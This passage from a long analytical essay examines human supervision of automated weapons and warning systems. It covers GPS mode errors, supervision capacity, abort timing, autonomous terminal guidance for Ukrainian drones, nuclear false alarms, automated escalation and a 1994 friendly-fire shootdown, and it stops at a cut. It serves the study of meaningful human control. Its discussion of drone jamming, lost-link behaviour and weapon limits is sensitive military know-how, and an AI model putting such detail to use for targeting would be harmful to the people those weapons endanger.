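A supervisor can be alert and still act on a false idea of what the machine is doing. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode, taken when the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in each mode. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, point out that every mode a designer adds gives the supervisor more to know and keep track of.

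On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force controller north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, was directing air strikes on a Taliban position. According to *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), the controller used a hand-held GPS receiver to calculate the target's coordinates in minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18. A B-52 bomber then approached, and its crew needed the coordinates in decimal degrees. The controller calculated and recorded these too, and then the receiver's battery died.

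After the controller changed the battery, the receiver came back on showing its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do. The controller read those coordinates to the B-52 crew. A 2,000-pound guided bomb hit the command post that the Americans shared with Afghan allies, including Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim prime minister. It killed three US soldiers and five Afghan fighters and injured 38 people.

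The bomb and the receiver both worked as designed, and the controller probably read the display correctly. But the controller did not realise that the battery change had switched the displayed coordinates from the target's position to the receiver's own. Loeb's account relies on one unnamed senior defence official, who called the mistake understandable and blamed training.

In *Combat fire support*, Harel blames the design, arguing that the receiver should not have changed mode by default, that any change it made by itself should have set off an alert, and that the aircraft's crew should have told the controller where the bomb would land so that the controller could check. The first two remedies are sound. The third depends on how the crew describes the location. If the crew had read back the coordinates, they would have repeated the wrong figures, which the controller expected to hear. The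 crew would have needed to give the aim point's distance from the controller, or plot it on a map with the friendly positions. Software can make the same comparison and refuse any target within a few hundred metres of the person who sends it.

In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for a day after its GPS receiver changed mode with little warning. Johnson, Shea and Holloway describe the accident in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*. When the GPS antenna failed, the receiver switched to estimating position from speed and heading. It sounded a warning for about one second and displayed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning. All the officers knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them. They plotted positions by hand as a check, but took those positions from the same GPS receiver, and the ship ended up 17 miles off its track.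 Bainbridge advised that in such cases automatic systems should fail obviously.

### How many seconds are left

A commander can estimate before a battle whether a supervisor will have time to think:

**time for judgment = distance ÷ speed − detection time − communication time − weapon flight time**

The distance runs from where sensors first detect the contact to the last point where the defenders can usefully hit it. In the invented cases below, a ship must hit the contact while it is at least two nautical miles away. The crew needs 15 seconds to confirm a track and 20 seconds to pass reports and orders, and the interceptor flies for 10 seconds.

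| Contact | Distance | Speed | Travel time | Left for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft first seen at 56 miles | 54 miles | 420 knots | 463 seconds | 418 seconds |
| Cruise missile first seen at 15 miles | 13 miles | 500 knots | 94 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Supersonic missile first seen at 15 miles | 13 miles | 1,500 knots | 31 seconds | −14 seconds |

An officer with seven minutes can check the aircraft's height twice, call it by radio and ask another ship. An aircraft that carries long-range missiles would leave much less time, because the crew would have to stop it farther out. Forty-nine seconds is enough for perhaps one check. In the supersonic case, the missile gets through before the crew has finished its routine steps, so a rule that requires consent in effect means not defending the ship. Madison and colleagues list timely human judgment and intervention among the elements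 of meaningful human control, but the supersonic case leaves no time for either.

A commander can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Halving the communication time gains 10 seconds, which still leaves the time for judgment below zero in the supersonic case. A radar aircraft that detects the missile 60 miles away raises the travel time to 139 seconds and leaves 94 for judgment. If nothing can make the number positive, a human has to make the decision earlier, when the commander chooses where and when automatic fire is on. Bainbridge similarly concluded that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

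All these figures are for a supervisor who is already paying attention and knows the situation. Someone who has watched an empty screen for two hours may take all 49 seconds to work out what the alarm refers to.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

One person may also have to watch many weapons at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave a name to the number of robots that one person can operate. A common estimate is:

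**fan-out = time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each check takes + 1**

If a drone can fly safely for 300 seconds without attention and each check takes 30 seconds, one operator can supervise 11 drones, with ten flying by themselves while the operator checks the other. The operator finishes checking the eleventh drone just as the first needs attention again.

That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that no drone has to wait. Course notes from MIT (2009) distinguish three kinds of waiting: while the operator understands and solves a problem, while a drone queues behind others, and before the operator responds to a new situation. If the operator takes 30 seconds to notice that a drone needs help, each check in effect takes 60 seconds and the limit falls from 11 drones to 6.

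In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in simulation that counting the time drones wait for the operator cut the number one person was predicted to control by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from the operator's loss of situational awareness. Even when the system acted by itself and the operator only handled exceptions, the number fell by 36 percent. A predicted limit of 11 drones would fall to about four with the first cut and seven with the second.

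Other studies give similar numbers. The earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell list ranged from 1 to 12 aircraft and from 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did themselves. In a NASA study reported by Aerospace America, operators who saw still pictures of mock-up displays for 10 vehicles said that monitoring so many would significantly diminish their attention. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a test of performance.

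The closest test on weapons involved the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can take a new target in flight. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles to urgent targets. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. Performance dropped once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the drone example, an operator of 11 drones is constantly busy, so the 70 percent threshold gives 7.7 drones. Tomahawks follow planned routes and need little attention on the way, so 12 may be too many for weapons that search for targets among civilians.

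One person can command a drone swarm despite these limits by supervising a few groups instead of each drone. Julie Adams and colleagues studied exercises of the US research agency DARPA in which one commander controlled more than 100 small drones and ground robots by ordering whole groups to carry out prepared tactics. The commander was overloaded at times, but only briefly, and completed the missions.

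The exercises do not show that one person can approve 100 attacks. If all 100 vehicles in such a swarm found different targets, a commander who spent 30 seconds examining each target would need 50 minutes. A commander who wants a person to examine every target should base the number of weapons on how long the examinations take, not on how many weapons one person can steer.

### What an abort command needs

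For an abort command to work, someone has to notice the mistake and reach the person at the controls, who then has to act. The link has to carry the command, and the weapon has to turn away. If each of these five steps works 90 percent of the time, the abort works only 59 percent of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the same jamming or confusion often breaks several steps at once.

The people in the chain need authority as well as information. On the cruiser Gettysburg's radio circuit, nearly five minutes passed without a cease-fire order after a pilot protested. A crew can shorten this delay by letting anyone on watch order a stop and requiring approval only to resume fire. This will also give some real attackers a few more seconds.

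The weapon also needs something safe to do when its operator calls off the attack. An interceptor can destroy itself in the air. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it attacks, can climb and circle again if it has enough battery or fuel. A glide bomb has no engine and can only steer towards another point within reach, so the crew has to pick an empty one before releasing it.

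Time limits this control too. Suppose a loitering munition dives from 2,000 metres away at 50 metres per second, so that it reaches its target in 40 seconds. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice a person near the target and 5 more to decide to abort. The link takes 1 second, and the munition needs 4 to pull out of its dive. The abort therefore takes 15 seconds, during which the munition travels 750 metres. The operator can save someone who comes into view early in the dive, but not a cyclist who rounds a corner when the munition is 600 metres away.

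Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it receives no signal. It can continue unless it is ordered to stop, or it can stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The second design is safer for bystanders, because a broken link ends the attack. It also gives the enemy an easy defence, because jamming the link stops the weapon. The war in Ukraine has pushed both armies towards the first design.

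### Drones that finish the attack alone

Much of the fighting in Ukraine now involves first-person-view drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed. The link often fails near the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and because many targets have jammers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian drones of this type failed to reach their targets.

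Terminal guidance is the main technical answer to a lost link. The pilot marks a target on the video, software locks on to that part of the image, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch even if the link breaks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research organisation, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

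The gain may be smaller for good crews. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew with an international team in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that 43 percent of the team's sorties hit the intended target. A success rate of 75 percent is five times 15 percent but less than double 43 percent. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. They also count only hits on the intended target, and a commander needs to know what the other drones hit.

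When a drone under terminal guidance loses its link, the pilot cannot see the target in the final seconds, when the view would be best. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies on for 20 seconds. At 100 metres the target would look five times as large as when the pilot marked it, and the pilot might have recognised a friendly marking or a civilian car. Without the link, a pilot who misidentified the vehicle can no longer correct the mistake. The scene can also change, since a bus at 50 kilometres an hour can travel almost 280 metres in those 20 seconds.

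The pilot also cannot rely on the software to correct mistakes. Both armies use tanks of Soviet design, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so recognising a tank by its shape does not establish which side is using it. If smoke covers the target, an image tracker may lock onto a similar shape beside it.

Jamming by one's own side makes these problems worse. A jammer fills a frequency with noise for every receiver in range, so Ukrainian jammers can bring down Ukrainian drones unless units agree on frequencies and flight times. A jammed drone with terminal guidance might continue instead of crashing, which is useful if the pilot has already marked an enemy vehicle. But this is dangerous if the drone is programmed to look for a target whenever it loses the link, because a friendly jammer will often be close to friendly troops.

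A commander should therefore distinguish between a weapon that completes an attack on a target the pilot chose before the link failed and one that selects a new target after losing contact. The US directive on autonomy in weapons makes the same distinction by prohibiting semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications from selecting targets that no operator had chosen. Even the first design can do harm if minutes pass between the choice and the impact.

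Fibre-optic drones, which both armies were flying in 2025, are another way to overcome jamming. The pilot controls the drone through a thin cable that unrolls behind it. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but within that range a commander can overcome jamming without losing the ability to abort an attack.

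### Limits that work without a link

If the time for judgment is negative, or the link is likely to fail, an abort command cannot be the main safeguard, and the controls have to be in the weapon before launch. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three kinds of control from the international debate: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where and how long people use it; and human interaction during use. Live supervision lets people respond when circumstances change and the planning assumptions no longer hold. Without it, the commander has to set the other limits tightly enough that the assumptions will probably still hold at the end of the weapon's use.

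Commanders can calculate a time limit from how quickly the area changes. If civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 8 percent in ten minutes and 39 percent in an hour. A loitering munition should not search for an hour merely because its battery allows it. The limit should also be shorter if the commander last saw the area half an hour ago.

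A geographic limit is only as accurate as the weapon's estimate of its own position. Where jamming blocks GPS, a drone may navigate by its motion sensors, with an error that grows with distance. A drone that drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown may be 400 metres out of position after 20 kilometres, so the programmed boundary has to lie at least 400 metres inside the real one. If a village is 300 metres from the target, this limit cannot protect it, and the commander needs a different weapon or a working link.

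When a limit expires, the weapon has to become harmless. Mine makers have dealt with this problem for longer than drone makers. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A 1996 treaty protocol requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of the mines scattered still works as a mine after 120 days.

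The backup is needed because a self-destruct device can fail. If it fails in one drone out of ten and an independent battery cut-off fails in one out of a hundred, about one drone in 1,000 stays armed. This calculation doesn't hold if both depend on the same clock, because a single clock fault could disable both. Even a disarmed drone contains explosives that can injure whoever picks it up, so crews should record where each one was due to come down.

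### Showing the plan, and handing tasks back

Where supervisors still have a link to the weapon and time to intervene, designers can try to keep them better informed. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed that a machine's display should show its current and planned actions, the reasons for them, the predicted outcome, and how uncertain that outcome is. Their proposal applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the machine.

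In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested whether people make better choices when a software agent explains its plans. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and the agent offered two plans for each mission. Its preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked information that the person had. The display showed the plan alone, with reasons, or with reasons and expected outcomes. People made better choices when the display showed more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

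This is encouraging for mission planning. But an agent that is wrong in three cases out of eight keeps people alert, while the supervisor of a weapon may wait months for the first error. The supervisor also has only seconds to decide, rather than a planning session. Puscas warns that displays meant to explain an AI system also add complexity, which can weaken human control. Onnasch and colleagues found no benefit from clearer displays in their 18 experiments, although they had too little data to rule one out.

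The operator of a weapon in flight most needs to know its present mode, the object it is heading for, how many seconds remain to abort, and what will happen if the link fails. An operator who sees "abort possible for 12 seconds" knows how long they have to decide. Bainbridge writes that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if faster methods exist.

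Designers can also return some of the automated work to operators. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, all the participants were poor at noticing the system's failures. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the system resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over the monitoring.

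The result agrees with Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. An air defence crew could identify contacts by hand for ten minutes of every hour, with its launchers set to safe and another battery covering the sector. The experiment covered only three half-hour sessions, so commanders would need to test how long the benefit lasts on a real watch.

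The handover needs care because moving tasks between person and machine gives the crew one more mode to lose track of. If the computer returned identification to the crew at the height of a raid, it would add to their work at the worst moment. If it did so without a clear announcement, it could leave nobody identifying a contact. The automation should keep each task until the person taking over says aloud that they have it.

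## Checking nuclear attack warnings and avoiding escalation

Nobody can call back a nuclear ballistic missile after launch, whereas an operator can sometimes call off a drone as it dives at its target. The last chance to prevent a mistaken nuclear launch is therefore when officers and political leaders decide whether a warning of attack is real.

### How a warning forms

In 1980 two US senators investigated a series of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the warning system worked at the time. Satellites detected the infrared light of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. Because these sensors rely on different physics, an event that causes a false alarm in one will rarely cause one in the other.

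The data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. Its computers combined the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and from some of the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could check NORAD's results against some of the original data.

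When a signal was doubtful, the duty officers held a conference call. If the signal might indicate a threat, a second-level conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third level would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened it. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,850 first-level conferences, about seven a day, of which 147 concerned possible threats to North America. They held four second-level conferences, none of which involved an attack. This record gave officers good reason to doubt any single alarm.

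They also had little time to resolve their doubts. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one can take much less. If officers need eight minutes to assess a warning, a 30-minute flight leaves 22 minutes to reach the president, decide and send orders, while a ten-minute flight leaves only two. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir in which Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

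### Four false warnings

| Date | What the display showed | What contradicted it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack, including over 200 submarine-launched missiles | Satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles, then 200, then other numbers | The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers changed without any pattern and differed between command posts | Officers at the same command posts |
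| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles launched from the United States | The number was too small for a first strike, and no radar confirmed it | The Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov |
| 25 January 1995 | A rocket resembling a US Trident missile | Its course did not threaten Russia | Russian radar officers and their superiors |

In 1979, a simulated attack meant for a test entered NORAD's live warning display, according to a memo from US Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that their direct data did not match the display. Brown wrote that a second-level conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts that judgment at eight minutes after the test data appeared.

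By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Brown was too confident, because NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly.

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled them replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported incoming missiles. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so when Strategic Air Command (SAC) called to ask about the missiles, NORAD's staff could say only that they had no sign of a launch.

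Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the officers went back to the raw sensor data. But SAC had already ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a second-level conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference set off standard precautions, and a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

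Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and removed the missile counts from the test message. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

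One of these alarms nearly reached the president. In Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was woken by a call at 3 a.m. and told that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places it on 3 June 1980. The time of the first call fits the 1980 alarm, when false data first appeared at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. But Gates blames an exercise tape, which fits the 1979 alarm, so his memoir may combine the two incidents.

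In 1983, Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct the cause of the false alarm in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced the glare of reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensor. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported one launch and eventually five.

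The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, this made Petrov suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating under the conditions. He checked other satellites, whose readings matched, and tried to get visual confirmation, but the weather was too poor. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

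According to Russia Matters, a blog on US-Russian relations, one of Petrov's reasons was that the ground radars had detected no missiles. This was weak evidence at first. Forden and colleagues write that the satellites could give about 30 minutes of warning and the radars about 15, so the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

The Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that reflections could not cause false alarms from both satellites at once.

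In 1995, Norwegian and US scientists launched a large rocket from Andøya, Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Russian officers worried about a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars before a larger attack. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes an officer at the warning station as saying that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and required no extraordinary action.

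President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used, for the first time, the "nuclear briefcase" that links the president to military leaders. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger at 3 out of 10 and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Podvig's assessment of the launch risk is more convincing because he explains how the Russian system works. But there is too little public evidence to establish when Yeltsin learned of the rocket.

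### Which checks deserve trust

Independent sensors did the most to show that the 1979 and 1980 warnings were false. They helped because they were working, could have detected an attack, and did not send their data through the failed component. A watch officer should therefore know the minute by which each sensor should detect a given kind of attack, and should not treat the lack of a detection before then as evidence of a false alarm.

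Access to the raw data mattered as much, because SAC and the Pentagon would have had no contradiction to notice if they had received only NORAD's results. Petrov had less to check against, because the Soviet satellites reported before any other sensor could check their reports.

Context is a weaker check. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. That was a good reason to doubt that the warning showed a planned first strike on Soviet missile forces, which would need hundreds. But it doesn't rule out an accidental launch, or a small opening attack on radars or leaders. Russian officers took a single rocket seriously in 1995 because it could have been such an attack. An enemy that knew the other side dismissed small attacks could also take advantage by launching one.

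### Does the record show that people are a reliable safeguard?

Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system places human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked in 1980. Both statements describe those incidents fairly, but they are weak evidence that human judgment would work in the next incident.

Four correct outcomes are too few to establish a low failure rate. If people wrongly confirmed half of all serious false alarms, they would have about a 6 percent chance of getting four out of four right. If they got 95 percent right, they would have an 81 percent chance of getting four out of four right, but only a 36 percent chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. The thousands of routine conferences add little evidence, because most of those cases were easy.

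The record is also selective. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, few people would be left to study it, so survivors would see no such war in the record however high the risk was. People would have survived to record smaller failures, such as a single mistaken launch, so the absence of these is some evidence that the safeguards work. But secrecy also hides some cases, as when the Soviet leadership kept the 1983 alarm from the public until the 1990s.

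The officers also worked under different pressures. In 1979 and 1980, American officers could check other sensors within about a minute. Chatham House estimates that Soviet officers in 1983 had eight to 15 minutes for checks, and Petrov had to decide before any radar could help. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also objects to blaming a cheap chip for faults in the design of the whole system, which he sees as "normal accidents" of a complex organisation.

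Soviet officers made a fatal misjudgment in the same month that Petrov judged correctly. On 1 September 1983, they were tracking a US reconnaissance aircraft when a Korean airliner strayed off course near it, and they confused the two on radar. A Soviet pilot following the airliner reported flashing lights, but officers on the ground were not alarmed and ordered him to fire. All 269 people aboard the airliner died.

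Several levels of command stood between Petrov and a launch, so it is also misleading to say that he alone prevented a war. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have reached the General Staff automatically. Podvig says that the standard Soviet and Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before launching. A confirmed warning could still have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces for a launch order. Petrov's decision removed one step towards war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that nuclear war could easily have resulted if he had trusted the machine, but nobody knows what officers at the next level would have done.

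### When one side's machine reacts to the other's

An alert meant as a precaution can look like a threat to the other side. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to the American alert and start a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule it out, and hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

Automated weapons could shorten such a chain to seconds. Suppose two hostile fleets patrol the same strait. Fleet A's software jams any radar that locks on to its ships. Fleet B's software classifies jamming as the start of an attack and turns its armed drones towards the jammer. Fleet A's software shoots down the approaching drones, and Fleet B's software then fires at the ship that shot them down. If each reaction takes three seconds, the ship comes under fire 12 seconds after the radar lock. Each commander learns a minute later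 that the other side has fired.

Both commanders may have approved these rules as reasonable self-defence. The mistake is in how the two sets of rules combine, which neither commander could test because the other side kept its rules secret. Both commanders are misusing their systems, because neither fully understands what their own system will do when it encounters the other.

Such an exchange grows or fades depending on how strongly each side responds. If A sends 1.5 drones for every drone B sends, and B sends 0.8 for every one of A's, each full round is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as large as the last. After ten rounds, the exchange is about six times its original size, even though B always sends fewer drones than A just sent. If B sent only 0.6 for every one of A's, the factor would be 0.9 and the exchange would die out. B's commander cannot know how small a reply must be to end the exchange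 without knowing A's rule for responding.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, calls the extreme case a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares it to the stock market, where programs trade in milliseconds, too fast for people to step in, and have contributed to sudden price collapses called flash crashes. Militaries face the same pressure to automate, since each has to go faster to keep up with the others. But no authority can switch off both sides' weapons in a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

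One good objection is that ships and missiles take minutes or hours to travel, which gives people time that traders do not have. The argument is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, jamming and drones at close range than for a nuclear exchange between continents. Horowitz adds that leaders want to control escalation themselves and have little reason to hand it to software. Even so, a fast clash at sea could leave leaders with a war they hadn't chosen and very little time to stop it. Horowitz also acknowledges that fear of losing quickly could lead states to launch on warning or to give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

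In a RAND wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. This signal is risky because an opponent cannot easily see a software setting. It is threatening partly because the commander gives up some control. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

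The game can show ways a crisis could go wrong, but not how likely they are. The players imagined future systems in a conventional conflict, and other players or another scenario might have produced a different result. Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory and recommend more games.

Commanders can reduce the danger without knowing the opponent's rules. They can limit automatic fire to incoming weapons and require a person to approve any attack on the ship or base that launched them. They can also require a person to renew permission after a fixed number of automatic shots. Both limits slow the response to a real attack, and the limit on shots could leave a ship exposed during a large raid.

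### AI in warning systems, and what states have promised

AI might detect launches faster or find patterns that people miss. But Horowitz points out that there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train the software on simulations. An enemy might also deceive it. Too much trust in the software may lead officers to accept a false warning that Petrov would have questioned, or lead governments to stop having an officer check warnings at all.

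Horowitz also gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces test critical systems strictly, and a state that is confident its weapons would survive a first strike has less need to react in minutes. The greater danger comes from a state that lacks this confidence. The Soviet Union, for example, built Perimeter partly because it feared that a US strike would kill its leaders. In some accounts, Perimeter could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if it detected an attack and got no response from the General Staff.

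Several governments have promised to keep people in control:

- In 2022 the United States committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year.
- In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
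- In December 2024 a US law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.
- In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Its resolutions do not bind states.

None of these is a treaty, and none lets one state inspect another's software. Sixty countries have also endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which is not binding either. In 2026 Horowitz still described an agreement on human involvement in early warning as a possibility. Horowitz also proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

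The promise by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that leads to it. A state could keep that promise even if its president relied on software alone for warning of an attack. The US commitment of 2022 is broader because it includes the information behind the decision, but it doesn't specify what the human must be able to see. In 1980, officers could dismiss the false warning because they could compare NORAD's numbers with the sensor data and see that the two conflicted. If an AI system merged all the data into one assessment, a person in the loop could have no way to notice such a conflict.

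## Investigating why a mistaken attack happened

Scott Sagan's objection to blaming a chip for the false nuclear alarm of June 1980 was about where an explanation should stop. Investigators of a mistaken attack often settle that question without noticing, through their error model, meaning their general idea of how accidents happen.

According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, investigators of military air crashes in 1947 concluded that pilot error was the cause. The pilots seemed to be at fault because they were closest to the failure and other pilots had flown the aircraft successfully. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots read instruments and worked controls, and found that features of the cockpit systematically produced mistakes. Tracing a mistake to the cockpit leads investigators to recommend a better instrument, which also protects the next pilot, instead of only retraining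 the one who made the mistake.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and 12 other countries protected Kurds in northern Iraq and banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters inside this no-fly zone. The General Accounting Office's review for Congress, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), gives a detailed account. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, adds much about the people directing the aircraft.

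The day's flight plan listed times for other flights but only "as required" for the helicopters, because the Army's schedule kept changing. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. Commanders had made an exception for the helicopters' frequent trips to Zakhu, a town near the Turkish border, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

The helicopters checked in with an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft, and landed at Zakhu. About half an hour later they reported they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone, but gave the destination as a code word. The AWACS controller did not recognise the word or look it up, and assumed the helicopters would stay near the border.

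The helicopter crews were still using the IFF code for flights outside the zone, and they were on a different radio frequency from the F-15s. Even on the same frequency, they could not have talked to the F-15 pilots unless those pilots had turned off an anti-jamming mode that the helicopters' radios lacked.

The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters. At about that time the helicopters flew among mountains, their signals faded, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. Two minutes later the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, detected something flying low and slowly. He queried it in Mode I, a general identification signal, and got no friendly reply. When he tried the encrypted Mode IV, a friendly reply appeared for about a second, then vanished.

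Wickson reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The controller first answered that the radar showed nothing there. After the second report, the controller confirmed a contact but did not say that it might be friendly. Yet the AWACS had begun receiving the helicopters' IFF replies about seven minutes before the shootdown, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

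Each pilot flew past the helicopters once. Wickson looked at them for three or four seconds, and the wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, for two or three. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them resemble the Hind, an armed helicopter that Iraq flew. Wickson identified them as Hinds and asked May to confirm. May answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people aboard died.

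The pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS who could have stopped the attack. The officer knew about the interception but did not expect the pilots to fire so soon. The pilots had no reason to hurry. The mission director on the ground told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters could leave the zone.

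Official bodies drew different conclusions from this evidence. The accident board traced a chain of events from unclear task force guidance to the misidentification. An Air Force task force identified two breakdowns in individual performance, one by the AWACS crew and one by the fighter pilots. One official counted over 130 separate mistakes, but such a long list explains little without an account of how the mistakes are related.

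### Holes in the defences

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most dangers but has holes. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors by people at the scene. Others are latent conditions, meaning weaknesses that managers or designers created long before. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

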